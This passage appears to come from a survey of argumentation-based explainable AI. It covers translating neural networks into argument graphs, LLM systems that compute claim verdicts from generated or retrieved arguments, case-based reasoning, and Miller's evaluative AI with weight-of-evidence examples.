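The total for h₁ is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and φ(1) is 0.731. The total for h₂ is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and φ(0) is 0.5. The output's total is 3 × 0.731 − 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.693, and φ(0.693) is 0.667. In odds, the output starts at about 0.61 to 1. The support from h₁ multiplies this by about 8.96, and the attack from h₂ multiplies it by about 0.37, so the final odds are 2 to 1.

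x₁ is a pro argument on its route to the output through h₁, which contains no attacks, and a con argument on its route through h₂, which contains one. Cutting only the link from x₁ to h₁ lowers the output from 0.667 to 0.333, while cutting only the link from x₁ to h₂ raises it to 0.760. By contrast, x₂ is a con argument on both of its routes, because it attacks the output's supporter and supports the output's attacker.

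Feature attribution reduces all this to one number per input. Using an input with both features at 0 as the baseline, the calculation behind SHAP gives x₁ a score of +0.188 and x₂ a score of −0.203. The score for x₁ is correct as a net effect, but a reader would take x₁ to be a mild reason for the output, when it is both a strong reason for it and a weaker reason against it.

Reading a positive weight as a support only works if activations cannot be negative. Some networks use tanh activations, which range from −1 to 1. A neuron with an activation of −0.8 lowers the activations of the neurons it has positive connections to, so the sign of the weight alone would mislead the reader about the neuron's effect for that input.

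### Merging neurons that behave alike

The exact graph is as large as the network. Suppose a network takes 30 measurements of cell nuclei and predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant, using one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Its graph has 3,100 links, and 100 routes lead from each measurement to the output. A second hidden layer of the same size raises these figures to 13,100 links and 10,000 routes per measurement. Trained weights normally include both positive and negative values, so practically every measurement counts both for and against the output, and the reader learns very little from the distinction.

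Potyka accepted that networks remain hard to understand after translation because they are large and dense, and thought the equivalence was more useful in the other direction. A person can draw a small argument graph, convert it into a sparse network, and use the usual training procedure to learn its base scores and weights from data.

*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) instead shrinks the trained network before translating it. It runs a set of examples through the network and records the activation of every hidden neuron. Within each layer, it groups neurons with similar activations across the examples and replaces each group with a single neuron. The new neuron's bias and incoming weights are averages of the group's, so that it behaves like a typical member. Its outgoing weights are sums, because it has to replace the combined effect of all the members. Inputs and outputs stay as they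 are. Potyka's translation then turns the smaller network into a graph.

The method has a global and a local version. The global version compares activations over the whole dataset and produces one graph for the network. The local version explains the output for one input, so it compares activations over similar inputs and gives the closest ones the most weight. Two neurons can then share an argument if they have similar activations on those inputs, even if they differ on others.

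The tiny network shows why the local version needs to compare neurons across a neighbourhood of the input, not just at the input itself. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the totals for h₁ and h₂ are both −1, so their activations are identical. Merging them gives a neuron with a weight of 1.5 from x₁, a weight of 0 from x₂, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 1. The merged network gives the same output as the original for this input, 0.442. But in its graph, x₂ has no effect, whereas changing x₂ to 0 in the original network would raise the output to 0.682. At that neighbouring input, the activations of h₁ and h₂ are 0.5 and 0.119, so including it in the comparison gives a reason to keep the neurons separate.

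Heavy merging can also preserve an output while changing the reasons for it. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, illustrate SpArX with a small network that classifies irises. For the flower in their example, one of the three neurons in the second hidden layer has an activation of 1.00 and the other two are close to 0. SpArX merges the three into one argument with a strength of 0.0001. The scores for the three species hardly change, but the merged graph has no counterpart to the fully active neuron. In tests on four datasets, Peacock and colleagues find that merging generally preserves the influence of arguments on the output, but not that of individual links.

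The original method also has difficulty with deep networks because it groups the neurons in every layer by their activations in the unmerged network, even though merging the early layers changes the inputs to later ones. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, compress one layer at a time. They merge the first hidden layer, run the data through the merged version, and use the resulting activations to group the neurons in the next layer. In tests with up to 20 hidden layers, this kept the compressed network closer to the original network.

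Kim and Lee measure how hard a graph is to read by multiplying the numbers of groups in its hidden layers. In a fully connected network, that product is also the number of routes from any one feature to an output. Even if merging leaves only two arguments in each of 20 hidden layers, there are 2²⁰ routes, or just over a million. Merging within layers can make a shallow network readable, but a deep one also needs a way to leave out layers.

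### Filters as arguments

In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) deliberately leave some of the network's layers out of the graph. Their method first selects the neurons, or groups of neurons, that may become arguments, and connects them wherever the network has a path between them. It then classifies the connections as attacks, supports or other links and gives each argument a strength derived from the network. Finally, it determines how much of the graph to show and in what form.

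Albini and colleagues want at least one hidden layer in the graph because a network can reach the same answer in different ways. They compared pairs of similar inputs, such as a text and the same text translated into French and back, whose predicted probabilities differed by less than 5%. Hidden-layer activations still differed by between 19% and 41% on average, depending on the network. An explanation that connects only inputs and outputs cannot show that difference.

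The main example from Albini and colleagues is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters over its input. Theirs has 20 filters and sorts news articles of up to 150 words into four topics. The words, filters and predicted topic become arguments. To find the links between them, they use layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique that distributes the output's score backwards over the neurons that contributed to it. Positive shares become supports and negative shares become attacks. The size of the share determines the argument's strength, and the strength of any argument above the words should equal the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers.

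A word that affects several filters becomes a separate argument for each one. The graph is therefore a tree, and every argument is either pro or con. In the tiny network, x₁ would appear twice, as a pro argument under h₁ and as a con argument under h₂.

For one article the full graph had 73 arguments, so the display shows only the strongest few. Filters have no names, and Albini and colleagues call the arguments that represent them basically "black-boxes". The display shows each filter as a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most in a sample of training texts. Clicking on the cloud highlights the words in the current article that support or attack the filter. Rago reproduces an example in which a filter that responds roughly to military terms attacks the topic "Business". The reader has to guess each filter's meaning from its cloud, which is hard when the filter responds to an odd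 mixture of phrases.

The method leaves many choices to the designer, and these can produce quite different graphs. For VGG16, a much deeper network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, the graph runs from the pixels to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer and then directly to the predicted class. It contains only supports, so a user sees no reasons against the class. Albini and colleagues left out attacks partly for simplicity and partly because they think attacks have no natural role in that task. For a small network trained on the COMPAS data, they add a third kind of link, critical support, for a connection whose removal would switch off its target. This helps a user look for bias by identifying features without which the prediction would have been different.

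### Images, prototypes and debates

With images, the main problem is finding arguments that a person can recognise. In *ProtoArgNet*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) train a new image classifier for this purpose instead of explaining an existing one. Its arguments begin with prototypes, which are learned representations of small image patches such as a bird's beak or tail. After training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image, so every prototype can be shown as a picture.

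A conventional convolutional network first converts the image into a 7 × 7 grid of locations. ProtoArgNet compares each of its 1,024 prototypes with every location, keeps only the best match for each prototype, and allows at most one prototype per location. The next layers work like a feed-forward network, except that each neuron holds a grid of values instead of one number. These layers combine the matches into a single grid for each class, called a super-prototype, and the sum of its values is the score for that class. SpArX then merges hidden grids that behave alike and translates the layers into a QBAF.

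Positive values in a super-prototype mark the regions that resemble the class, and negative values mark those that differ from it. Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Baird's sparrow whose tail they coloured black. The head supports the class "Baird's sparrow" and the tail attacks it. In a brain scan classified as showing a meningioma, usually a benign tumour, some regions attack that class and support glioma, a malignant one. A radiologist would then know which part of the scan to re-examine.

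The grids also preserve each part's position, which earlier prototype classifiers ignored. Ayoobi and colleagues tested this on images of coloured shapes in a 3 × 3 arrangement. An image belonged to the positive class if some row had a triangle at one end and a circle at the other. Eight earlier prototype classifiers scored about 50%, no better than guessing, because they detected only which shapes were present. ProtoArgNet scored over 99%. On a standard set of bird photographs, it reached 85.4%, against 83.6% for the best of the eight.

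Merging had little effect on accuracy for the birds, which was unchanged with 80 of the 400 hidden grids left and 85.1% with 24 left. A bird photograph activated about 25 prototypes on average, compared with 95 for the rival method that used the fewest. But the argument graph covers only the upper layers. The convolutional network below them computes how closely a patch resembles a prototype, so the graph cannot explain why the black tail was rated unlike a sparrow's.

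In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) keep the existing classifier and explain its output with a debate. They first learn a set of recurring visual features for each class and train a stand-in classifier to imitate the original using these features. Two agents, both small neural networks, then argue over an image. The proponent argues for the class the classifier ranked first, and the opponent for the class it ranked second.

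The agents take turns adding one visual feature to a shared graph, as a support if it comes from the proponent and as an attack if it comes from the opponent. The other agent adds the feature to its private graph as an attack or a support, depending on how it affects that agent's own confidence in the top class. This is why Kori and colleagues call the exchanges free. In their example, one diner objects to a pizzeria because there is pineapple on the pizza, while another, who likes pineapple, counts the same fact in the restaurant's favour. The debate over an image ends when the agents agree or when new features are too similar to earlier ones.

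Restricting the debate to the top two classes suits the way people ask for explanations. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* that someone who asks why a model chose one answer often wants to know why it didn't choose a particular alternative. For example, stripes explain why an animal is a zebra rather than a horse, but eating plants is a better reason to rule out a tiger.

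The debates are simple because every feature attacks or supports the top class directly, so neither agent can rebut the other's argument. There is no equivalent of the loan case's argument that the bank's payment system was down. Most debates about a well-trained classifier ended without agreement. With one type of network, the agents agreed on 24% of animal faces and 42% of human faces. When Kori and colleagues trained the classifier on data with 10% of the labels switched at random, agreement rose to 44% for animal faces and 54% for human faces. They attribute the increase to features of one class leaking into those of another, so agreement in this system can indicate a problem with the classifier. The debate is about the stand-in classifier, so it explains the original only as far as the stand-in imitates it accurately.

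### Transformers

Large language models use a different architecture, the transformer, and Potyka's translation does not carry over to it directly. A feed-forward network has the same weights for every input. A transformer also contains feed-forward layers, but between them it has attention, which calculates from each input how much every word should draw on the others. One could take the attention weights for a single input as given and draw a graph with them, but it would show what each word contributed and not why the model gave it that much attention, which is often the more interesting question. Size is another obstacle, since a graph of even a few hundred neurons is unreadable without merging.

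In 2024, Rago knew of no argumentative translation of transformers and noted that most work on neural networks concerned feed-forward or convolutional ones. The later methods described above also use these two kinds. Kim and Lee and Peacock and colleagues refine SpArX for plain feed-forward networks, ProtoArgNet relies on a convolutional network, and Kori and colleagues mention transformers only as a possible subject for future work. In their 2026 list of current uses of argumentation, Yin and colleagues cite ProtoArgNet and the free exchanges for images. Their example involving language is claim verification, in which a language model writes the arguments and a graph computes the verdict. Rago had suggested a similar approach, an argumentative "wrapper" around the language model, as a simpler route than translating the model's own neurons.

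## The view that the decision should be computed from the arguments

In an argumentative wrapper, the language model only supplies arguments, and a fixed rule such as DF-QuAD computes the decision from them. The model's neurons remain unexplained. People who favour this design think it removes the main difficulty with post hoc graphs, because the graph is itself the reasoning and nobody has to measure how much a reconstruction left out. Freedman and colleagues compare such a system to a decision tree, whose rules both classify an input and explain the classification.

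In 2009, Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade proposed a method that collects arguments for and against each option, uses an abstract framework to work out which arguments are acceptable, and chooses an option accordingly. The framework then serves as the explanation. A survey by Čyras and colleagues describes this method and a 2014 film recommender that did not recommend *Hulk* to a user called Ana. An argument against the recommendation attacked the argument for it, and nothing defeated the attacking argument. The recommender built its arguments from logical rules, which somebody has to supply. Later systems get their arguments from more readily available sources, such as records of past decisions and language models.

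### Past cases as arguments

Case-based reasoning decides a new case by comparing it with similar old ones. In *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (2016), Čyras, Satoh and Toni treat every past case as an argument that consists of a set of factors and a yes-or-no outcome. They add a default case, which has no factors and carries the outcome to assume when nothing is known, and the new case, which has factors but no outcome yet. Two rules determine the attacks:

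- One past case attacks another, or the default case, if their outcomes differ and the attacker has all the target's factors and at least one more. If several cases with the attacker's outcome form a chain of growing sets of factors, only the smallest one attacks.
- The new case attacks every past case that has a factor the new case lacks.

The answer is the default outcome if the default case is in the grounded extension, and the opposite outcome otherwise. A past case can attack only a less specific past case, so the graph has no cycles.

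Suppose a bank uses this method to decide whether to refuse a loan, with "no" as the default. Factor A is that the applicant missed payments last year, and factor B is that the bank's payment system was down when those payments were due. The bank refused a past applicant who had only A, which gives the case ({A}, yes). It did not refuse another applicant who had both, which gives ({A, B}, no). The first case attacks the default case, and the second attacks the first.

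A new applicant has only A. The new case attacks ({A, B}, no), because this applicant cannot point to an outage. Nothing attacks the new case, so it enters the grounded extension in the first round. ({A}, yes) enters in the second round, because the new case attacks its only attacker. The default case stays out, so the answer is yes, meaning the bank should refuse.

If the applicant has both A and B, the new case attacks nothing, so ({A, B}, no) enters in the first round. In the second round, it defends the default case against ({A}, yes), and the answer is no.

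| New case | Past cases it attacks | Other accepted cases | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | ({A, B}, no) | ({A}, yes) | yes |
| {A, B} | none | ({A, B}, no), default | no |
| {B} | ({A}, yes), ({A, B}, no) | default | no |
| {A, C} | ({A, B}, no) | ({A}, yes) | yes |

In the last row, C is a factor that no past case contains, such as a recent house move, and it has no effect.

The explanation is a dispute between a proponent, who defends the default outcome, and an opponent. For the applicant with only A, the proponent first assumes that the bank should not refuse. The opponent cites the earlier applicant who missed payments and was refused. The proponent replies with the applicant whose missed payments coincided with an outage, and the opponent answers that there was no outage this time. Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues work through a similar example in *Data-Empowered Argumentation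 for Dialectically Explainable Predictions* and show that the dispute also reveals what would have changed the outcome. In the bank's case, evidence of an outage would have changed it.

In the main example from Čyras and colleagues, Bob wants to rent out a spare room for £800 to £900 a month and asks whether that is reasonable. The default answer is yes. In the records, small rooms go for less, but a small room with an en-suite bathroom and a small room in an open-plan flat were both in Bob's price range. Bob's room is small, en-suite and open-plan, and the building has a gym. The method outputs yes and can give either compensating feature as the reason. If the records also contain a small, en-suite, open-plan room outside the price range, the answer changes to no, because that case attacks both of the cases that supported yes.

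They then add a room with the same three features that is next to a motorway and does fall within the range. Bob's room has no motorway nearby, so it attacks the added case and the answer remains no. A person might object that a room away from a motorway should be worth at least as much as one next to it. The method cannot make this inference because it has no information about which outcome a factor favours. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) notes that some other models of case-based reasoning do take this into account.

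Čyras and colleagues prove that the grounded extension contains all the nearest cases, whereas the common nearest-neighbour method may ignore some. A past case is nearest if all its factors occur in the new case and no other such case has all of those factors and more. If there is only one nearest case, the method returns its outcome, whatever the default.

When several nearest cases have different outcomes, the default can determine the decision, and the decision can be the opposite of the default. Suppose the bank's only records are that it refused someone with missed payments and did not refuse someone with nine years in the same job. A new applicant has both factors. If the default is not to refuse, the case of missed payments attacks it and nothing answers that attack, so the bank refuses. If the default is to refuse, the case of steady employment attacks it and the bank does not refuse.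 *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) calls the default argument a sort of bias, but in this example the bias works against the default because its proponent has the burden of proof and must answer every objection.

Cocarascu and colleagues extend the method from legal-style factors to ordinary data, including tables, images and text. In their version, the user chooses what makes one example more informative than another, what makes a past example irrelevant, and what the default is. In one experiment, the past cases are mushrooms from a dataset of 8,124, described by 126 yes-or-no features and labelled edible or poisonous. The default is edible, so the system has to counter every relevant example of a poisonous mushroom before it calls a new mushroom edible. Two examples with the same features but different labels attack each other.

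Cases with all 126 features would be unreadable, so Cocarascu and colleagues first train a small neural network to select the most useful ones. The resulting graph fully explains how the system got from those features to "poisonous", but not why the network selected them. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) similarly uses a neural component to separate the objects in a picture before comparing the cases.

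### A language model writes the arguments

Many questions have no record of past decisions to draw on, so Freedman and colleagues have a language model write the arguments. They call this system an argumentative LLM, or ArgLLM, and apply it to claim verification, the task of labeling a statement true or false.

The first step is to prompt the model for one short argument that supports the claim and, separately, one that attacks it. The prompt allows the model to answer "N/A" if it finds no valid and convincing argument. At depth 1, the graph is then complete, with the claim and up to two arguments. At depth 2, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each argument, giving up to seven nodes including the claim.

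In the second step, the model is prompted to give each argument a base score, a percentage that reflects both how well the argument supports or refutes its target and whether it is correct. A true but irrelevant argument can therefore get the same score as a relevant but doubtful one, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. The claim gets either a neutral base score of 0.5 or a score from the model. DF-QuAD then computes the strengths, and the system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

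With a neutral claim at depth 1, the computation only compares two scores. The claim counts as true if the supporter scores higher than the attacker and false otherwise, including when they tie or when the model finds no argument on either side. The second layer lets one argument answer another, as the story about the payment system did in the loan case.

Computing the decision from the arguments differs from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. The model generates both as text, so the answer need not follow from the steps. It also differs from methods that split a problem into smaller parts. Freedman and colleagues give the example of whether drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. The question has no obvious parts, but there is a reason for (it is a traditional remedy) and a reason against (no scientific study confirms it).

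The ArgLLM paper's opening example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. A direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt both produced the answer "false". The ArgLLM, running on the open model Mixtral, generated a supporting argument that Kepler's works were once controversial (base score 0.85) and an attacking argument that began with the lack of precise historical records (base score 0.70). It gave the claim a final strength of 0.75 and labelled it true.

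The two arguments alone do not produce that figure. With a neutral claim, DF-QuAD gives

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575

which is still above the threshold but far less confident. To get 0.75, the base score β of the claim has to satisfy

β + (1 − β) × 0.15 = 0.75

so β must be about 0.71. The claim was therefore well above the threshold before anyone considered an argument, and the arguments added only about 0.04. A reader who sees the two arguments and the final 75% could easily think that the debate produced this confidence, when most of it came from a single number that the model assigned to the claim.

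The wording of the arguments matters too. Controversy over works is weak evidence that Spain banned them, and a lack of records is hardly evidence that it did not. A second layer of arguments could expose these weaknesses. Suppose the model added only an attack on the point about missing records, with a score of 0.9. The strength of that point would fall from 0.70 to 0.07, and a neutral claim would rise to 0.89. The reasoning would be easy to follow, but the conclusion would rest on an argument about controversy that somebody should have questioned.

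Whether the claim is neutral or scored therefore affects what the explanation contains. The arguments fully determine the verdict when the claim is neutral, but a scored claim also brings in information from the model that was not put into an argument. In tests by Freedman and colleagues, scoring the claim usually made the verdicts more accurate. The wording of the prompts also influences the verdict in a way the arguments don't show. Freedman and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt, found large differences in performance between them, and kept those with the highest average.

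### Passages from documents

An ArgLLM can only use what its model has learned, and it may invent evidence. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. But the documents may be irrelevant or contradict each other, and a reader cannot see how the model weighed them. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) turns the retrieved passages into arguments.

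Their system retrieves five or ten passages and asks a language model whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. It drops the irrelevant passages and, in a second prompt, asks which of the rest support or contradict each other. These relations run in both directions, so passages that contradict each other attack each other and the graph has cycles. Every argument, including the claim, starts at 0.5. The system uses quadratic energy in Potyka's continuous version, which allows cycles. It labels the claim true if it ends at 0.5 or above, whereas an ArgLLM labels a claim that ends at exactly 0.5 false.

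In their example, the claim is that drinking coffee improves cognitive performance. The system discards two passages about coffee's other health benefits and keeps three:

- Evidence 1 explains how caffeine improves attention and speeds up reactions.
- Evidence 2 reports studies in which moderate coffee drinking improved attention.
- Evidence 3 reports research that caffeine does not improve reaction time and may slow it.

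The published strengths are 0.52, 0.61 and 0.39 for evidence 1, 2 and 3, and 0.67 for the claim. These figures fit a graph in which evidence 1 and 2 support each other and evidence 1 and 3 attack each other. Evidence 2 has a supporter and no attacker, so its strength rises most, while evidence 1 has one of each and hardly changes. The system can summarise in one sentence that it accepts the claim because of evidence 2, even though evidence 3 counts against it.

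Someone who has read the underlying studies might trust evidence 3 more than evidence 1. Zhu and colleagues show that if this person changes the base scores to 0.9 for evidence 3 and 0.1 for evidence 1, the claim's score drops to 0.46 and its label changes to false. Users can also correct a link, for instance if the model has mistaken a supporting passage for an attack.

Starting every passage at 0.5 avoids asking a language model for a number, but it gives a clinical trial the same initial weight as a forum post. Mutual support also rewards repetition. Under quadratic energy, one passage that supports a neutral claim raises it to 0.6. If a second website copies the passage and the model marks the two as supporting each other, both passages rise to about 0.65 and the claim to 0.81. This increase is reasonable only if the two sources reached the same finding independently, and the graph cannot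 represent whether they did or one copied the other.

The arguments also depend on the search that found them. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) objects that ArgRAG leaves retrieval uninterpretable. The graph can show how the three passages about coffee led to the verdict, but not why the search found those passages and missed others. If the model marks every passage as irrelevant, ArgRAG asks the language model for an answer, so there is no graph to inspect.

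### Several models and one graph

Another way to get a wider range of arguments is to use several models. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) merges the models' reasons before reaching a verdict, because a majority vote would discard them. Three small open models, Llama, Mistral and Phi, each build a tree of arguments about the same claim. Unlike in an ArgLLM, each model can vary how many arguments it gives, up to three for each target, and whether they support or attack it, so it doesn't have to invent an objection when it has none.

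Ng and colleagues combine the trees by simple union, which keeps every argument, or by semantic merging. Semantic merging uses a small language model to measure how similar two arguments are in meaning, and joins them if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The choice between simple union and merging can change the verdict. Suppose all three models make roughly the same supporting argument, each copy has a base score of 0.6, and one attacking argument scores 0.8. In the simple union, DF-QuAD combines the three copies into a support of 0.936, and a neutral claim ends at 0.568, which counts as true. If merging turns the copies into a single argument scoring 0.6, the claim ends at 0.4 and counts as false.

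A separate model, GPT-4o mini, provides the base scores, because a model that grades its own arguments may repeat its errors. It assigns each argument one of seven labels, from "certain" to "uncertain", based on relevance, factuality and ambiguity, and the system converts the labels into numbers. A person can dispute a label more easily than a figure like 0.85. The claim itself either starts at 0.5 or gets one of five labels from "true" to "false".

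In a published example about Americans going to college, each of the three models gives three arguments. GPT-4o mini scores two of the nine at 0.05, so they have almost no influence. The claim's final score is 0.837, and the system correctly labels it true. When GPT-4o mini instead uses a chain of thought on the same claim, its reasoning shifts between several considerations and it labels the claim false.

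Such a graph suits forecasting, because people have to weigh reasons before anyone can check the answer. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes an earlier design in which people and programs debate a proposed change to the current forecast, vote on the arguments and then give their own forecasts. The system blocks forecasts that are irrational given a participant's arguments and votes, but it does not compute the forecast from the arguments.

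Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, compute a forecast from the arguments for and against it. They treat a future event as a claim and have several agents build argument trees about it. One type of agent is an ordinary ArgLLM, and another is an ArgLLM whose prompt also contains summaries of relevant news articles from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*. A third type uses the summaries directly as arguments, with a language model only classifying each one as a support, an attack or neither. This third type gave very low base scores on one of the two datasets because news summaries mostly report events rather than argue for anything, so Gorur and colleagues left it out of the combined graphs.

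The method merges trees one layer at a time, starting from the claim. It joins two arguments only if they are similar enough and both attack, or both support, the same target, so a pro argument in one agent's tree remains a pro argument in the merged tree. The merged argument gets either the average or the maximum of the original base scores.

In their worked example, two agents assess the same claim, which has a neutral base score. Both find a similar attacker, but the first agent gives it 0.2 and the second 0.7. The second agent also supports the attacker with two similar arguments. Each agent has a different supporter for the claim. DF-QuAD gives these results:

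| | First agent | Second agent | Merged, average | Merged, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score of the attacker | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Arguments supporting the attacker | none | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Final strength of the attacker | 0.2 | 0.811 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Arguments supporting the claim | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Final strength of the claim | 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.66 | 0.545 |

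Alone, the first agent would call the claim true and the second would call it false. In the merged graph the claim comes out true, and with average scores its strength is higher than the average of the agents' two final strengths, which is about 0.55. This is because the agents share their attacker, which counts only once, but their two supporters differ, so both count in full.

An argument's score doesn't rise when a second agent finds it too, since the average and the maximum of two equal scores are just that score, but ArgRAG gives agreement extra weight. Whether agreement deserves that weight depends on how independent the sources are, and models with similar training data are probably less independent than they look. Neither system measures this independence. Whether a pair of arguments counts once or twice might also depend on the similarity threshold, which Gorur and colleagues set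 at 0.5 because it gave the most accurate results in early experiments.

Gorur and colleagues considered ArgRAG as an agent but rejected it because their method needs trees and ArgRAG can produce cycles.

### Contests between arguments

All the systems above that use a model to score arguments have it judge each one separately. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, doubt that a language model can do this consistently, and think a model can more easily pick the stronger of two arguments. Their system therefore pairs every argument for a claim with every argument against it. A judge model compares one pair at a time and picks the more persuasive argument.

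The results go into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings. It gives each argument a rating θ such that a supporter a beats an attacker b with probability

θₐ ÷ (θₐ + θ_b)

The ratings of all the arguments about the same target add up to 1. The system then blends an argument's rating with the base score τ that the judge gave it in isolation:

new score = (1 − λ) × τ + λ × θ

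The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the contests count. A rule in the style of DF-QuAD calculates the final strengths.

In one example, the arguments for and against a medical claim start with equal base scores, so the claim scores 0.5 and the system would label it false. The supporting argument wins the contest, and its score becomes 0.7 while the attacking argument's becomes 0.4. Wadhwa and colleagues report that the claim's score rises to 0.8, but their formula gives 0.65 for a claim with a base score of 0.5. Either score changes the label to true.

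With one argument on each side, a single comparison gives the winner a rating of practically 1 and the loser practically 0, so a narrow preference by the judge counts as much as a clear one. With more arguments, the ratings are more informative but smaller, because they must add up to 1. Three supporters and three attackers have an average rating of one sixth, so blending will usually reduce all their scores. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. A tree with two layers and three arguments on each side of every target has 43 nodes and requires 63 comparisons.

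The contests also make the explanation harder to use. In an ArgLLM, an argument's base score is a judgement about that argument alone, so a reader can dispute it by reading the argument. In ART, the score also depends on which opponents the argument met. Adding an attacker would require new contests, which could change the scores of supporters that nobody disputed. The judge also picks the more persuasive argument, which is not always the true one, especially when both come from a model that writes fluently on either side. Wadhwa and colleagues use one model to write both supporters and attackers, and in some experiments it is also the judge. They acknowledge that a model in this role is prone to favour its own output, and they get better results with a larger, separate judge.

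### Changing the graph on screen

One reason to compute decisions from a graph is that people can then change the decision by changing the graph, but they need more than a diagram to do this. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website that runs an ArgLLM on any yes-or-no question and displays the arguments as linked boxes. Its example is the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. Each box shows an argument's text and confidence, with green links for supports and red links for attacks.

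A user who thinks the model has overrated an argument can move a slider to lower its base score. Users can also add a supporter or attacker with buttons on each box, or type an objection into a chat window, which the system turns into an argument and attaches in the appropriate place in the graph. They can upload PDFs for the model to draw on. After each change to the graph, the app recalculates the claim's strength.

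The settings let the user choose DF-QuAD, quadratic energy or a third rule, so someone who switches between them could think the evidence has changed when only the arithmetic has.

Dejl and colleagues limit generated graphs to two layers to avoid overloading users. But the app allows up to four supporters and four attackers for every argument, so two layers can contain up to 72 arguments besides the claim. The app works only with OpenAI's models, one at a time, and handles a single yes-or-no question for a single user.

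## The view that people should get the evidence and not a verdict

An ArgLLM shows its user reasons on both sides of a claim, but it also labels the claim true or false. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that for many important decisions a tool should leave out the label. In this approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the person picks a hypothesis and the tool presents the evidence for and against it. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls such tools "pre-conclusive" because the person reaches the conclusion.

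### Bluster and Prudence

Miller introduces the idea by describing two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you points for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller put the choice to an audience of over 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. The poll is weak evidence about software, since Miller also cites an experiment in which participants least liked the designs that made them think hardest.

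The main argument is that recommendations often don't affect people as designers expected. In many of the studies Miller cites, people paid little attention to the explanation, which designers had assumed they would read before judging whether to follow the recommendation. Some accepted wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and others rejected correct ones (under-reliance). Miller attributes much of this to fixation, in which someone looks for evidence about one hypothesis and neglects the others.

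The usual explanations do little to prevent fixation. A contrastive explanation, which answers "why A instead of B?", gives the evidence for A and against B, so someone who suspects that B is right gets no evidence for it. Some designs delay the machine's recommendation or make people commit to their own answer first, but they still explain only the machine's choice. Miller compares these designs to Bluster pausing before giving an opinion.

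Miller also draws on research into how experts decide. According to the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, experts use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to help with the search for evidence and leave the initial hunch to the person.

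Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without choosing between them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then see the evidence for and against melanoma.

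In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a working version that finds visual features in an uploaded photograph and gives each one a weight for or against the selected diagnosis. In one variant, the features have names, such as "regular pigmentation". In the other, they have only numbers, and the user has to work out what "Feature 3" means from a marked region and five training images that share the feature.

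Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. For decisions at scale, recommendations may work better. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. However, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found less over-reliance with this approach than with recommendations.

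### Weight of evidence

To show evidence for and against a hypothesis, a tool needs a way to measure it. Le and colleagues use weight of evidence, a statistic popularised by the statistician I. J. Good, which Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted for explaining machine learning models. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

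weight = ln(P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h))

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which Timmer and colleagues also used to measure support in Bayesian networks. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + weight

Suppose a fifth of the patients who come to a clinic with a bad cough have pneumonia. One patient has crackling lungs, which are six times as likely with pneumonia as without it, and a normal temperature, which is half as likely.

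| | Odds or likelihood ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Crackling lungs | 6 | +1.79 |
| Normal temperature | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Result | 0.75 | −0.29 |

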